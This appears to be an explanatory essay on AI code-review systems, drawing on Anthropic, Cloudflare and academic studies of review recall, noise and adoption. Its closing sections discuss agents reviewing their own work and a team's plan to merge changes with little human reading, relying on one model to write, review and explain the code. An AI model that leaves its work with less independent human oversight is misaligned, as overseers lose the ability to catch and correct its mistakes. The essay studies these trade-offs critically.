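The team has a better way to test the reviewer. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of Wang's post, engineers collected pull requests that had caused incidents or reverts and identified the bug in each one. They run the reviewer on this collection every day to measure its recall on bugs that someone eventually noticed. *The 80% Threshold* (2026), a blog post on Codex, cites a similar result from a June 2026 Anthropic report, which found that automated review would have caught about a third of past production bugs. Those bugs had already passed the checks in use at the time, so they were probably harder to find than average, and the reviewer's recall on all bugs may be higher.

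In one failure, an internal pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair in a single night. The team traced the lines that the reviewer kept flagging and found that about 59% had been there since the first review. The reviewer was mainly finding old bugs a few at a time, rather than bugs that the repairs had introduced, so a single review had left many of them out.

After the team changed its rules for repeat reviews, the share of internal pull requests that passed after one round of review and repair rose from 65% to 78%. The share needing five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. These figures would also improve if the reviewer missed more problems, so the team tracks recall along with the number of rounds.

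paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, objects that every AI reviewer in this process is Claude. In the developer's own logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. This is a good reason to get a second review, but not clear evidence for using a different model. Another review by Claude might also have found some of the 29 bugs, and the controlled experiments with several models suggest that much of the gain comes from having a stronger reviewer.

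### Cloudflare's specialised reviewers

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, first tried giving a model the changed lines and one broad request to find bugs. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) says the model made vague suggestions, reported nonexistent syntax errors, and advised adding error handling to functions that already had it.

Cloudflare replaced this with up to seven reviewers, each covering one subject, such as security, performance or documentation. Their instructions also list what to ignore, which for the security reviewer includes theoretical risks that need unlikely conditions and problems in unchanged code that the change doesn't affect. The company considers these exclusions the most valuable part of the prompts. A coordinating model then removes duplicates and doubtful findings, checking the source code when a finding's validity is uncertain. The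 number of reviewers depends on the size of the change and the files it touches, so a one-line spelling correction doesn't get all seven.

Cloudflare gives no error counts for its first attempt, and it changed the prompts, the number of models and the filtering all at once. It also calls its first prompt "half-baked", so a single reviewer with a careful prompt might have done much better. Still, Cloudflare agrees with OpenAI and Anthropic that an unfiltered list of a model's review comments is too noisy for daily use.

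In its first 30 days, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests). The median review took under four minutes, and the average review cost $1.19, less than a tenth of what Anthropic charges. No common test shows whether the more expensive reviews find more problems, or how many more.

Cloudflare's AI reviewers reported 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review. This total counts some faults more than once, because the system repeats a finding in each new review until someone fixes or dismisses it. Cloudflare writes that its security reviewer had the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but by its own counts the code-quality reviewer's share was 8.6%.

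Engineers can force an approval by commenting "break glass", and did so on 0.6% of merge requests. This low rate is weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because the system approves most changes with only minor findings, and engineers can dismiss a finding by replying that they won't fix it.

Cloudflare reports that its AI reviewers regularly miss several kinds of fault. They often lack information about why a system has its current design. They can detect that a change alters how other programs must call the code, but can't confirm that all those programs have changed to match. They also have trouble finding bugs that occur only when events happen in a particular order.

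### Independent studies of open-source projects

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examines 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from people. The adopted AI suggestions were also associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than the adopted suggestions from people.

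Over 95% of the AI comments proposed an improvement or reported a defect. Human reviewers did this too, but also asked why the code worked as it did, discussed tests, and explained things to the author. Between 85% and 87% of conversations started by an AI reviewer ended after its first comment. Some authors may have fixed the problem without replying, so a missing reply doesn't show that they rejected the comment.

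The comparison with people is an imperfect test of who finds more real faults. A human reviewer can often block a merge, and an author may accept a colleague's suggestion partly to avoid conflict. People also make fewer code suggestions than AI reviewers, perhaps because they make them only when they feel sure. Almost all the AI reviews were of code submitted by people. Only 928 conversations, or 0.3%, began with an AI reviewer commenting on an agent's code, and in 94% of those the agent was reviewing its own work.

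*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favourable figure, counting 37,512 of 53,086 review comments (71%) as useful. The comments were written by Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 Python projects, and one counted as useful if a person marked its thread as resolved or wrote that they had dealt with it. But the paper also cites an earlier study in which 60–70% of comments by language models remained unresolved.

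They also read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. The most common reasons for leaving a comment unresolved were that the suggestion was wrong or that the developer had chosen the design on purpose. Objecting to deliberate choices is a known risk with a reviewer that hasn't seen the original conversation. But only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments had received any reply, so these discussions may not represent the rest. Comments that included replacement code were the most likely to be resolved, and long or complex comments were less likely to be.

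### Why the figures differ

The published rates count different things:

| Source | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Engineers don't mark the finding as incorrect | Over 99% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | A person marks the thread as resolved or reports a fix | 71% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changes the code | 52.7% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The suggested code ends up in the codebase | 16.6% |

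A single set of comments could produce nearly the same spread. Suppose that three out of ten comments lead to changes that stay in the merged code, and two lead to changes in a pull request that the author later abandons. The author closes two more threads without changing anything, ignores another two, and marks one as incorrect. Of these ten comments, 90% were not marked as incorrect, 70% were resolved, 50% led to a change, and 30% affected the final code.

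The conditions of use also differ. OpenAI and Anthropic report on recent tools in codebases whose owners can adjust the reviewer every day. Zhong and colleagues include 16 AI reviewers, some older, in projects that may have switched one on with its default settings. Companies also choose which figures to publish. Independent researchers disagree too. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that studies of the same collection of agent-written pull requests reach opposite conclusions about acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents and projects they include.

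The share of comments that lead to a code change is also less informative when an agent responds to the review. If the agent acts on every comment, that share approaches 100% no matter how many comments are correct. According to @IT, the Claude Code team found that agents act on every minor comment, which adds rounds of review. Code authors at OpenAI often had Codex's help with the changes counted in the 52.7%.

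### Whether people read less after an AI review

Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. The harm depends on how much less carefully people then read. Suppose a person reading alone catches half of the faults, and an AI reviewer catches a third. If the person reads just as carefully as before and the two miss faults independently, together they catch two thirds. If the person stops reading, the team catches only a third, fewer than the person caught alone. To match the original half, the person must still catch a quarter of the faults that the AI reviewer missed. If the two tend to miss the same faults, the person has to read more carefully to reach that quarter.

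People often leave little trace of having read agent-written code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had been reviewed only by agents, and the remaining 16% had a recorded review by a person. But people can read a change without commenting on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports, from earlier research, that people who do take part often direct the agent instead of reviewing its code independently.

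None of this shows that AI review caused people to read less. Projects that let agents submit code may have had less human review to begin with, and Anthropic says its customers' developers were skimming many pull requests before it released Code Review. Some evidence suggests the opposite, since Zhong and colleagues found people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on agent-written code than on human-written code. The strongest evidence that AI review can narrow what people look at is still the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, in which developers who started from GPT-4's review concentrated on the places it had flagged.

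The Claude Code team wants people to read less of its code. Wang writes that most pull requests should merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, as long as reverts and incidents don't increase. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's view that no one keeps a complete picture of the codebase in their head. Engineers ask Claude to explain the parts they want to understand. They therefore rely on the same model to write, review and explain the code, so a mistaken assumption in the code could survive review and reappear in the explanation. The team tracks reverts and incidents but has no mechanism yet that automatically requires more human approval when they rise. Its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a person involved.
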